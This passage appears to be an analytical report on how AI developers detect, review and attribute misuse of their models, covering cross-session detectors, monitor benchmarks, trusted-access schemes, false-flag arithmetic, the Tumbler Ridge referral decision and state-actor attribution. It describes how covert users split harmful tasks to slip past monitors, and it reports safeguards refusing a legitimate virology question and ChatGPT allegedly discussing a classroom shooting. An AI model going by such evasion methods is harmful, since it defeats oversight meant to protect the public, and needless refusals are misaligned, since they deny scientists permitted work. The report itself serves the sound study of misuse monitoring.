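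If a sophisticated actor's requests look harmless, a harmless appearance proves neither guilt nor innocence. It would be dangerous for an investigator to treat that appearance as a sign of a sophisticated actor, because an innocent virologist's requests look harmless too and couldn't clear their name. Anthropic writes that such interactions can show clear warning signs when analysts put them in context. In the toxin cases, however, its analysts had plenty of context and still did not establish harmful intent.

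### Judging histories instead of messages

Several research groups have tried to automate this wider view. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes labeling a whole conversation separately for harmful intent and harmful content. A conversation gets only the intent label if the user probed the system and the model refused, and only the content label if harmful material turned up after an innocent request, perhaps from a document the model had retrieved. The distinction is useful, but nobody could have judged intent with confidence in the toxin cases.

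Checking the whole conversation matters most when harm builds up gradually. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies picture stories that spread a hateful message across several images. Checking individual prompts or images was not enough, but a monitor that followed the conversation caught a large share of the stories with very few false alarms.

Users can also spread a project over many conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore has detectors judge each user's requests together, and counts a detector as successful only if it flags an attacker before they finish a harmful task. A detector that rereads only the most recent requests can lose earlier evidence as harmless messages accumulate. Keeping a memory of up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests improved detection in tests on histories of 10 to 400 requests.

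Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, go further and ignore stated intent altogether. A user can write any purpose into a prompt, they argue, but finds it harder to disguise what the model produced. Their detector, Magnet, starts from lists, written by experts, of the components that an attack requires. A phishing attack might need a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. For each session j, a model reads the assistant's outputs and fills in a list of zeros and ones, vⱼ, with a one for every component it finds. Magnet then combines the user's n sessions:

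V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

The symbol ∨ means "or", so an entry in V is 1 if its component appeared in any session. Magnet flags the user once V contains a large enough share of the components for some attack. Repeated and harmless sessions don't change V, and a component stays in V once Magnet has found it.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

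| Detector | What it judges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | The 20 most suspicious messages in the user's history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | Components collected across all sessions | About 95%, calculated from recall and F1 | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's recall is three percentage points higher than the compression detector's, a difference of about five cases if half of the scenarios were harmful. In a separate test with cluttered histories, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43% at the heaviest level of clutter, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

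The results depend on conditions that real investigators often lack. Isak and Dressman studied only phishing and an incendiary device, and did not let attackers adapt to the detector. They also assumed that each attacker used one account, but the orthopoxvirus application came through an account that combined requests from a dozen people, and the Iranian hacker split the work across 16 accounts. Magnet has lists only for attacks that experts thought of beforehand.

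Dual use causes a further difficulty. A web developer might build a login page, write customer emails and set up a server within the same month, all for good reason, and the result would look like a phishing kit. Isak and Dressman's harmless examples probably include few such developers, because they came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and from failed attack attempts. Magnet can find people who have obtained the means to do harm, but the toxin researchers clearly had the means, so finding that would not settle whether their purpose was harmful.

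*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some transcripts, a user had divided a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on these, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful transcript had a 95% chance of receiving a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

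The monitors did much worse when Pramod and colleagues also tested whether they could locate where the harm began. To get credit, a monitor had to raise its first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. Every monitor performed poorly on this test when the goal had been split up. A mistimed alarm matters most when a monitor is meant to stop an attack, but it also weakens the evidence for an investigator, because the monitor may have flagged the right transcript for something unrelated to the harm.

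Calculating any of these scores also requires knowing the user's real purpose. Researchers can calculate an error rate for an attack because they chose the attacker's goal themselves. Nobody knows the toxin researchers' purpose for certain, so nobody can say how often a detector would be wrong about people like them. Precision would also be lower on real traffic, where harmful users are much rarer than in a balanced test.

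### Asking who the user is

A developer that can't tell what a scientist is planning can at least find out who the scientist is. Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes how such a system might work, based on banks' duty to check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious payments. A research institution would vouch for its scientists and could lose its own access if it vouched carelessly. Software would screen outputs for dangerous biology, and longer-term monitoring would compare each scientist's activity with their declared purpose. For example, a scientist who had declared work on influenza vaccines could generate sequences resembling viral proteins, whereas someone who had declared a study of mitochondrial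 genomes would face a review for doing the same.

A scientist's declared purpose gives investigators something to compare the requests with, and the name of someone to contact if they don't match, though it doesn't show what the scientist intends. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) similarly argues that controlling access lays a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. It proposes tiers of access based on each tool's risk, with criteria for deciding which users are legitimate.

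Developers have already adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, authority to apply and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Its terms also cover the organisation's controls against misuse by its own staff, presumably because a verified scientist can have a harmful purpose too. Organisations other than some government bodies must compensate OpenAI for third-party claims if someone uses the access in breach of the terms.

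Anthropic sells the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explained in September 2026 that Fable, the version open to everyone, would pass life-science research queries to a weaker model. Vetted professionals could use Mythos, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic developed its access programme for biologists with the US government and at first admitted only US organisations. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and a parallel programme covers cybersecurity teams.

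These arrangements disadvantage researchers without a recognised institution. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", and offers special access to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate academic plan for the company's specialised biology model, limited to laboratories at US universities.

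Some of the people affected describe their experience in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the answer when a virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates. The virologist's university had no institutional account and no budget for one. An immunology student in the United States had already given OpenAI identification but could not apply for access as an individual. Another user feared that the rules would further disadvantage scientists in Brazil and other countries with less equipment and computing power.

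The posts are anonymous, and anyone can claim to be a virologist, which is the problem verification should solve. The student suggested checking academic transcripts, grants and publications every year. This seems reasonable, because much of the burden comes from requiring an organisation that can sign a contract and accept liability. A developer could verify a person's scientific work without requiring such an organisation, but it would then have no institution to hold responsible.

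Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor independent researchers, and argue that people with no affiliation have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic agent. Their argument concerns specialised biological tools, which they contrast with general-purpose language models, and it is less convincing for a chatbot that also answers questions about cell acidity. Developers can reduce the burden on the public by making their safeguards more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut the number of biology queries passed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The update mostly helped people asking everyday health and educational questions, though, and professional researchers still had to seek special access.

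Verification also depends on whether the developer trusts the institution. Biopreparat could have vouched for all its scientists. The toxin researchers also had state support, which was part of what worried Anthropic. A developer that excludes such institutions is making a judgement about governments, and it will also exclude honest scientists who work under the governments it distrusts.

Verified access is practical in biology because relatively few people need help engineering viruses. A developer could hardly ask for credentials from everyone who wants help finding a supplier or running a companion app, and the Moscow manager and the dating-app studio needed no more specialised help than that.

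## How reliable is a warning, and how much misuse goes unnoticed?

Most people who misuse a model never apply for special access, so a developer has to pick them out of its ordinary traffic. Because almost all of that traffic is harmless, even a very accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations and the base rate of harmful ones is one in 100,000, or 1,000 conversations in total. A classifier with 95% recall flags 950 of them and misses 50. If the classifier also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. Almost 100 million conversations are harmless, so it produces about 100,000 false flags.

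Precision is therefore 950 out of about 101,000, or 0.9%. In general, for a base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = r·b ÷ (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The flag raises the chance that a conversation is harmful from one in 100,000 to about one in 106, but a developer that banned every flagged user would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

A second review helps a lot. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones.

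| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | | |
| After the classifier | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% | 95% |
| After the second review | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% | 85.5% |

The review raises precision about fiftyfold, but more than half of the remaining cases are harmless, and the review also discards 95 harmful conversations that the classifier caught. At five minutes per flag, human reviewers would need about 8,400 hours, which is more than four people's work for a year.

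OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar process. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff review them alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. A limited number of serious cases then go to deeper investigation. The extra context matters because a second review removes false flags well only if it uses evidence the classifier didn't have. A reviewer who sees only the sentence that triggered the classifier will probably make many of the same mistakes.

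Precision also depends on how common each kind of harm is. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, as might be true of spam, the same classifier would have a precision of about 49%. If only one in 10 million were harmful, its precision would be about 0.01%. The rarest harms are often the most serious, so warnings of serious harm are often the least reliable.

### Published error rates

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic found hundreds of hackers' accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, but gives no precision or recall for either. Researchers who build experimental detectors publish such figures, but usually for test sets in which harmful cases are far more common than in real traffic.

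Magnet, the detector that looks for the components of an attack, had a recall of 75% and a precision of about 95% on 336 test scenarios. If half of those scenarios were harmful, it caught 126 of 168 attackers and wrongly flagged about 6 of 168 harmless users, a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At the same error rates, on a service where one user in 10,000 was an attacker, only about one in 480 flagged users would be an attacker.

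That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Some of Magnet's harmless cases were failed attack attempts, which are harder to tell from successful attacks than a request for a recipe is. But even if Magnet's false-positive rate were a hundred times lower on real traffic, only about one flagged user in six would be an attacker.

Developers sometimes publish figures that imply an upper limit on their classifiers' precision. For example, Anthropic's updated safeguards for Fable 5 diverted about 85% fewer biology queries in testing. If the update let through no additional harmful queries, at least about 85% of the queries the old safeguards diverted in that test were harmless. A developer might accept that many false alarms if a diverted query only gets a weaker answer. But a classifier that is wrong this often would be a very poor basis for banning users, and a worse one for reporting them to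 the police.

Live cases occasionally give a partial figure for recall too. Claude refused nine in ten of the Iranian hacker's openly malicious requests, but that rate covers only the most obvious requests from one person whom investigators had already found.

### Why missed cases are harder to count

A developer can estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct, by checking a sample of them. Some will remain ambiguous because even a full record may not reveal the user's purpose, but reviewers at least know which conversations to check. To estimate recall, the share of harmful conversations that were flagged, they also need to know how many were missed.

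The obvious way to estimate how much misuse goes unnoticed is to audit a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the invented example, 50 of the almost 99.9 million unflagged conversations are harmful, or about one in two million. Staff who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a harmful one.

An audit that found no harmful conversations would reveal very little about how many the classifier missed. If a random sample of n cases contains no harmful ones, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With a sample of 10,000 conversations, there could still be about 30,000 missed cases in the whole service. The audit therefore couldn't distinguish the example's 95% recall from recall as low as 3%.

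Random audits work much better for common misuse than for rare misuse. If one unflagged conversation in 500 were spam, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 examples. For rare harms, a developer can sample more heavily from conversations that the classifier scored just below its threshold. This finds narrowly missed harmful conversations with little review, but not those that scored far below the threshold. No audit can cover content that the developer never stored, so the sample mostly excludes customers with zero data retention.

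Developers can use planted test cases instead of searching for misuse. Staff write harmful conversations, put them through the system and count how many it flags. If it catches 190 out of 200, its recall on that set is 95%. Developers can repeat the test after every update to see whether a classifier has become worse at catching something. But the result applies only to the kinds of misuse the testers thought of, and real users adapt. Anthropic writes that sophisticated threat actors continuously test its safeguards.

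Recall can also differ between a company's own models. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the United States had used Claude for several weeks to plan work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages, using only two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says this is because its classifiers robustly block such work on its stronger models. If so, a test on the stronger models would have shown high recall while the project continued on the weaker ones.

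Outside tips are the third source of evidence, and they can reveal kinds of misuse that neither auditors nor testers considered. Anthropic's Kenyan and Central African inquiries both began with such tips. A single tip shows that a developer had missed some misuse, and a large collection of them could support an estimate of how much.

Suppose a developer has found 60 influence operations, and outside researchers independently identify 40 that used its model. If ten operations appear on both lists, the developer found a quarter of the researchers' cases. If it also found a quarter of all operations, the estimated total is 60 ÷ 0.25, or 240. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

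The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, which they probably aren't. A careless operation is easier for everyone to find, so it is more likely to appear on both. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Outsiders also see some kinds of misuse much better than others, since propaganda has to appear in public while a phishing email goes to one person's inbox. To use the method, a developer would have to record tips about operations it already knew of, not only tips that started new inquiries.

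### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's study of hackers, which covers 832 accounts, is much larger than its collections of case studies. These were only some of the accounts the company banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues chose them because investigators knew enough about the activity to compare it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of the methods hackers use.

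Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods and matched them to the database, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat actor's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or possible impact. The scoring system adds these parts instead of multiplying them, so an account that produced working malware can score highly even if nobody has identified a victim. They say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

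The sample is good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen. For example, 560 accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. At least this many of the accounts Anthropic banned did these things, regardless of how it selected the sample.

Percentages are harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts in their study misused Claude Code, and concluded that coding agents had become hackers' default way of using AI models. But a coding agent's logs contain the detail that would qualify an account for the study, while a hacker who asked a few questions in the chat app would leave much less to match against the database. The share among all hackers who use Claude could therefore be well below 80%. The study also doesn't cover hackers who use other developers'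 models or run open-weight ones.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could in principle explain the whole increase. The odds that an account in the sample was medium risk or higher rose from about 0.5 to 1.28. If the mix of hackers had stayed the same, a riskier account's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk account's, would have had to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level.

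A change that large seems possible in a year when Anthropic was improving its detection of hacking, though nothing in the study shows that it happened. Guru and colleagues also point out that in more accounts, users asked for help inside networks they had already entered. This is a sensible reason to suspect a real shift, but the evidence comes from the same sample, and both measures would have risen if Anthropic had become better at spotting work inside compromised networks.

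The next edition will be even harder to compare with this one, because Anthropic used the results to update its classifiers to catch more of the highest-risk accounts. If the update works, high-risk accounts should make up a larger share of the accounts Anthropic bans, even if hackers behave as before.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of hackers using AI is growing. The evidence they give is that the share of riskier accounts is rising, but that could happen even if the total number of hackers using AI fell. A rise in bans wouldn't prove growth either, because the developer might just be catching a larger share of misuse. Suppose 10,000 accounts misuse a model one year and the developer catches 2% of them, leading to 200 bans. If misuse falls to 7,500 accounts the next year while detection improves to 4%, bans rise to 300.

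Bans can also lead to more bans, because some users return under new identities, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did. A developer that bans the same person every week would record 52 bans in a year. Guru and colleagues sometimes call the 832 accounts "actors", but the number of people could be smaller.

A developer could separate changes in misuse from changes in detection by keeping an old classifier running beside the new one. If the old classifier, with the same settings, flags a growing share of conversations, the traffic must have changed. Users might only have become more careless, or more harmless users might have started asking about security, but the share flagged would still be a better measure than the number of bans. Running the new classifier on last year's conversations would be even better, but most unflagged API content is deleted after about 30 days.

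### A 30-day search for state-linked research

To find biological research, Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it calls adversarial, rather than collecting accounts that had already broken its rules, as it did for hacking. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic does not say how many.

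The search is good evidence that scientists at these institutions do not mainly use Claude to alter viruses and redesign toxins, although someone who read only Anthropic's five biology case studies might assume they do. It also shows why an association with such an institution is a poor warning sign by itself, since it would point mostly to civilian research.

The number 35 comes from a search of only the activity that Anthropic could associate with an institution. The search would have missed scientists who used an unknown reseller or a zero-retention service that never stored their content. The chikungunya platform alone had dozens of such users, so the true number for all research of this kind on Claude could be a good deal higher.

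Multiplying 35 by twelve to get a yearly total would also be a mistake. A laboratory that uses Claude every month would be counted twelve times, while a scientist who used it only for an annual grant application would probably not appear in the 30 days of records. Longer records would help with both problems.

Anthropic's search also had no comparison group. Universities in countries that Anthropic does serve also study viruses and toxins, and some of that work must have dual-use potential. Unless Anthropic applies the same search and criteria to those universities, nobody can say whether dual-use research is more common at the institutions it calls adversarial.

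Anthropic concludes that state actors of concern "routinely" evade its access controls to use Claude for dual-use research. The case studies show that some do, but this search can't show how often, because successful evasion would keep their work out of the results. The same problem affects Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. Those models' safeguards may be very effective, but the report ended in August, less than three months after the release of Fable 5, and undetected attacks would have led to the same finding.

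### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then attacked a local secondary school. DW reported that the shooter killed five children and a teacher there before dying by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

The best source on OpenAI's decision is a letter that its vice president of global policy sent to a Canadian minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to inform the police. They closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral to the police.

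The Decoder, relaying an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, reported that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the chats and some saw them as warning signs, but management decided against reporting the user to police. OpenAI confirmed soon after the shooting that it had considered doing so, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The RCMP, Canada's national police force, said that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting.

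Lawsuits by victims' families make the warning sound more specific. One of them says OpenAI's systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict O'Leary, because the phrase could name a broad category that covers both violent talk and real plans. If so, the label alone would not show which of the two the reviewers had read.

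The user had also opened a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered it only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who return, but it missed this account until the name came from outside the company, and such misses are hard to count. OpenAI could not have used the second account's contents when deciding on a referral in June 2025, but finding the account earlier could have prompted a new decision before the attack.

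So it matters which account any published chat came from. In September, Mother Jones magazine described alleged conversations in which ChatGPT vividly discussed a shooting in a classroom. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the article did not describe its sources. If the reviewers saw such exchanges in June, their decision looks much worse. If the exchanges came from the second account, the failure was mainly in detection.

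The chats should help to settle this. On 3 December a US judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed, but allowed narrow redactions, including for practical information about weapons. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) gives 8 December as the release date.

Anyone who reads the chats now knows about the attack, so the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. In June 2025 the reviewers had an account full of violent scenes, but they did not know that this user would attack a school, or when, and they knew that many people who write about violence never hurt anyone. An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so the reviewers may have applied the threshold correctly. If they did, the fault lay in the threshold, under which a danger with no known date led to nothing more than closing the account.

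OpenAI has since changed how it applies the threshold. Its April policy still requires an imminent and credible risk, but no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town to apologise for not alerting the police, and the company confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was genuine.

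O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would report it under the new criteria. This is a significant admission, but she made it knowing what the user had done. A fairer test would mix the June file with others from the same month, remove anything that revealed the outcomes, and ask experienced reviewers which accounts they would report. OpenAI missed a strong warning if they chose this account and few others, but the warning was weak if they also chose 500 accounts whose owners harmed nobody, although reporting all 501 might still have been the right policy.

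OpenAI also says in the letter that it began consulting experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the revision started before the attack. New criteria normally apply only to new cases, but if OpenAI had also applied them to recently banned accounts, it might have reported this account in time.

### When should a developer call the police?

A low chance of violence can justify a report if the violence would be bad enough. Let p be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, e the chance that a report would prevent it, H the harm of the attack and C the cost of reporting someone who would have done nothing. Leaving other considerations aside, a developer should make the report if

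p × e × H > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false report, and that police would prevent one in four of the attacks reported to them. Reporting a user is then worthwhile if the chance that they are a real attacker is above about 0.4%, which means accepting up to 250 false reports for each real attacker. If a false report were ten times as harmful, the threshold would rise to about 4%.

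Much of the disagreement about Tumbler Ridge is about these quantities. The British Columbia government sued OpenAI in September and argued that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Whether this claim about e is right depends on what the police already knew, what the law would have let them do in June, and whether doing it would have made a difference in February.

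OpenAI emphasised the harm that referrals to police can cause. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm looking for clients in the case, cites a company statement that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Futurism raised the possibility that someone could impersonate another person and type violent threats to send armed police to the victim's door. False reports also take up officers' time. If developers send many more of them, police may investigate each report less carefully, which would make referrals of real threats less effective.

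The harm from a false report depends greatly on what the police do next. In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer allegedly talked to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The police believed he wanted to avoid paying child support (Correio Braziliense, 2026). He spent 54 days in custody, and no court appears to have decided whether he meant it. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

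The missing replies could matter because a person might write something terrible in answer to a question, or as part of a story the model helped develop, and an investigator who reads only the person's messages can't tell. The OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, credits the arrest with preventing potential harm. It may have done so, but an arrest shows only that the police took the report seriously.

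A case in Florida provides much stronger evidence, because the user's behaviour outside ChatGPT supported the warning. The man had described plans to shoot his former girlfriend. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he had also called and texted her repeatedly and sent her photographs of guns he had bought. He pleaded guilty to charges that included aggravated stalking. OpenAI could read his account of this, but the police had to confirm what he had done. Even here, the guilty plea establishes the stalking and the threats, but not whether he would have killed her.

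This uncertainty makes it hard to learn from referrals, because a real attacker and a harmless fantasist can both hurt nobody after the police intervene. A developer that doesn't report a user learns of its mistake if the user then commits a crime that makes the news. The public will hear about the worst failures to report, while most false reports stay private. A company that responds only to criticism will tend to report more and more people, whether or not its judgement improves.

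OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo pointed out that the company did not give the number of arrests or charges, the countries involved or a figure for any earlier quarter. Nobody outside the company can estimate what share of the referrals identified real threats without knowing the outcomes. Outsiders would also need earlier figures to tell whether the new criteria have changed how often OpenAI calls the police.

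Other developers also have to decide when to report a user to the police. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so. With a public threshold, users would know what to expect and outsiders could judge decisions against it, but a careful attacker could also learn what not to type.

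OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. To estimate how often its referrals to the police are right, it would need to ask the police what they found after each one and count the cases where they found no danger. To look for missed threats, it could check the names of people charged with serious violence against its accounts, as it did after Tumbler Ridge. That would mean searching the records of people not yet convicted, and it would still miss anyone who had signed up under another name.

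## How does a developer work out who is behind an account?

People can easily sign up under a false name, so the name on an account rarely identifies a determined user. Investigators look for connections between accounts, servers, files and public information, and they often group related accounts before they can name anyone. Anthropic labels each group "GTG" (Generative Threat Group) plus a number, such as GTG-1002 for the suspected state-sponsored group in its November 2025 report.

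Investigators may try to identify the operator who types the requests, the operator's employer, or a state sponsor that directs or pays for the work. They can identify one of these without the others. Anthropic identified two members of a hacking group in Hunan, China, as undergraduates, and knew that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. It called their work espionage but named no employer or sponsor. In another case, it traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had paid for them.

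### Evidence of identity

A developer can start with telemetry, but users can fake much of it. A VPN replaces a user's network address with one in another country, and resellers supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Anthropic linked to Moonshot, the Chinese maker of Kimi, appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Telemetry helps most when a user makes a mistake, such as logging in once from the office.

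A user's language narrows the possibilities only a little. Anthropic's September report describes two apparently unrelated French-speaking hackers, and people speak French in dozens of countries. Users can also translate their prompts before sending them. The language of the output is even weaker evidence, because a model can write in languages that the user doesn't know.

Working hours have similar problems. If requests arrive from nine to six Moscow time and stop on Russian public holidays, the user may work in a Russian office. But Istanbul and Nairobi share Moscow's time zone, and a careful operator can work at night. Coding agents also keep sending requests while people sleep. The Hunan group's research continued while its members were away, so an investigator would have to separate the prompts people typed from the ones software sent.

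Shared infrastructure can be much stronger evidence, depending on how many other people use it. The effect of a match on the odds that two accounts belong to the same group is

odds after = odds before × P(match | same group) ÷ P(match | different groups).

Suppose the odds that two accounts belong to the same group start at one to 10,000, and accounts in the same group have a 50% chance of sharing a server. If only one unrelated pair in 100,000 shares a private server, then sharing one raises the odds to five to one. If the two accounts instead share a busy VPN address, as one unrelated pair in 100 would, the odds rise only to one to 200. Anthropic found a shared commercial VPN address in two of its Chinese surveillance cases. A match like that is a useful lead but weak evidence by itself.

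Investigators also can't multiply these ratios unless the matches are independent. A reseller might give hundreds of customers the same kind of email address, payment card and network connection. Matches on all three would then show only that two users had bought access from the same reseller.

Reused files can connect people who share no accounts or servers. Anthropic linked an influence operation to the Iranian opposition group MEK partly because its members used the same playbook in every workspace. But people also copy files from each other. One influence operator was building a course to teach others the workflow, and unrelated hackers use the same public attack software. Someone could also plant a distinctive file to frame another group.

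Users' statements about themselves are often the most specific evidence of who they are, but also the easiest to invent. The user who worked on the anti-torpedo weapon claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic thought the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer. Users have a reason to lie about their identity when they ask for something the model might refuse. A job title in the footer of a document meant for colleagues is more believable, because the user wasn't trying to persuade the model.

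Outside reporting can supply a name that is missing from the logs. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a platform for profiling people in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic attributed the work to S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor, or someone acting for it. The platform's features closely matched those in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. This supports the attribution, though competitors sell similar features and an investigator who has read the brochure may notice the similarities more readily than the differences.

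### What a confidence level covers

A confidence level describes how well the evidence supports a judgement. High confidence usually means that good evidence from several sources agrees, while low confidence usually means that the evidence is thin or fits other explanations. A confidence level applies to one claim, not a whole case, and is not a probability.

Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts in a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents belonged to the same actor. It had only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body. A reader who saw only "high confidence" in a summary could easily apply it to the claim about who the actor was.

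Four other cases from the same report show how much the level of identification can vary.

| Case | Operator | Employer | State sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, espionage | A Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz", and possibly others | Not named | Russia, consistent with reporting on Midnight Blizzard |
| Iranian propaganda | Users of three accounts, one linked to a director-level official | Three named institutions | The institutions are state bodies |
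| Recruitment of Uyghurs in Syria | An unnamed user working in Chinese | Probably a contractor (low confidence) | Probably Chinese state security |
| Drone swarm | A small freelance team in Russia | None identified | Funding claimed but unverified |

### The hotel Wi-Fi hackers

GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. Its operators broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that delivered malware. Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

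Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (July 2026) describes the same hotel campaign. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard because of similar phishing methods, ways of stealing email and victims. One malware program Microsoft found used the name "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc". The name is deliberately unremarkable, but the match and the shared hotel method together make a coincidence unlikely.

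The Russian agency responsible is harder to identify. In April, Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) described a similar way of redirecting internet traffic but attributed it to Forest Blizzard, a group in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to CPO Magazine, the security firm ReliaQuest also linked a similar hotel campaign to the GRU group. Microsoft acknowledged the resemblance in July but still attributed the campaign to Midnight Blizzard. An interest in Ukrainian drones doesn't show which agency was responsible, since both would presumably want to know about them.

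Attributing a Claude account to the SVR requires three judgements to be right. The account must belong to the hotel hackers, the hotel hackers must belong to Midnight Blizzard, and Midnight Blizzard must work for the SVR. If each had a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, there would be about a 73% chance that all three were right. The claim that the hackers worked for Russia is safer, because it would still be true if they worked for a different Russian agency.

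The Anthropic and Microsoft reports are also not fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, so the reports' agreement is weaker evidence than if each company had reached the same conclusion alone. The companies did have different evidence, since Microsoft could examine infected computers and network traffic, while Anthropic could read the operators' instructions to Claude.

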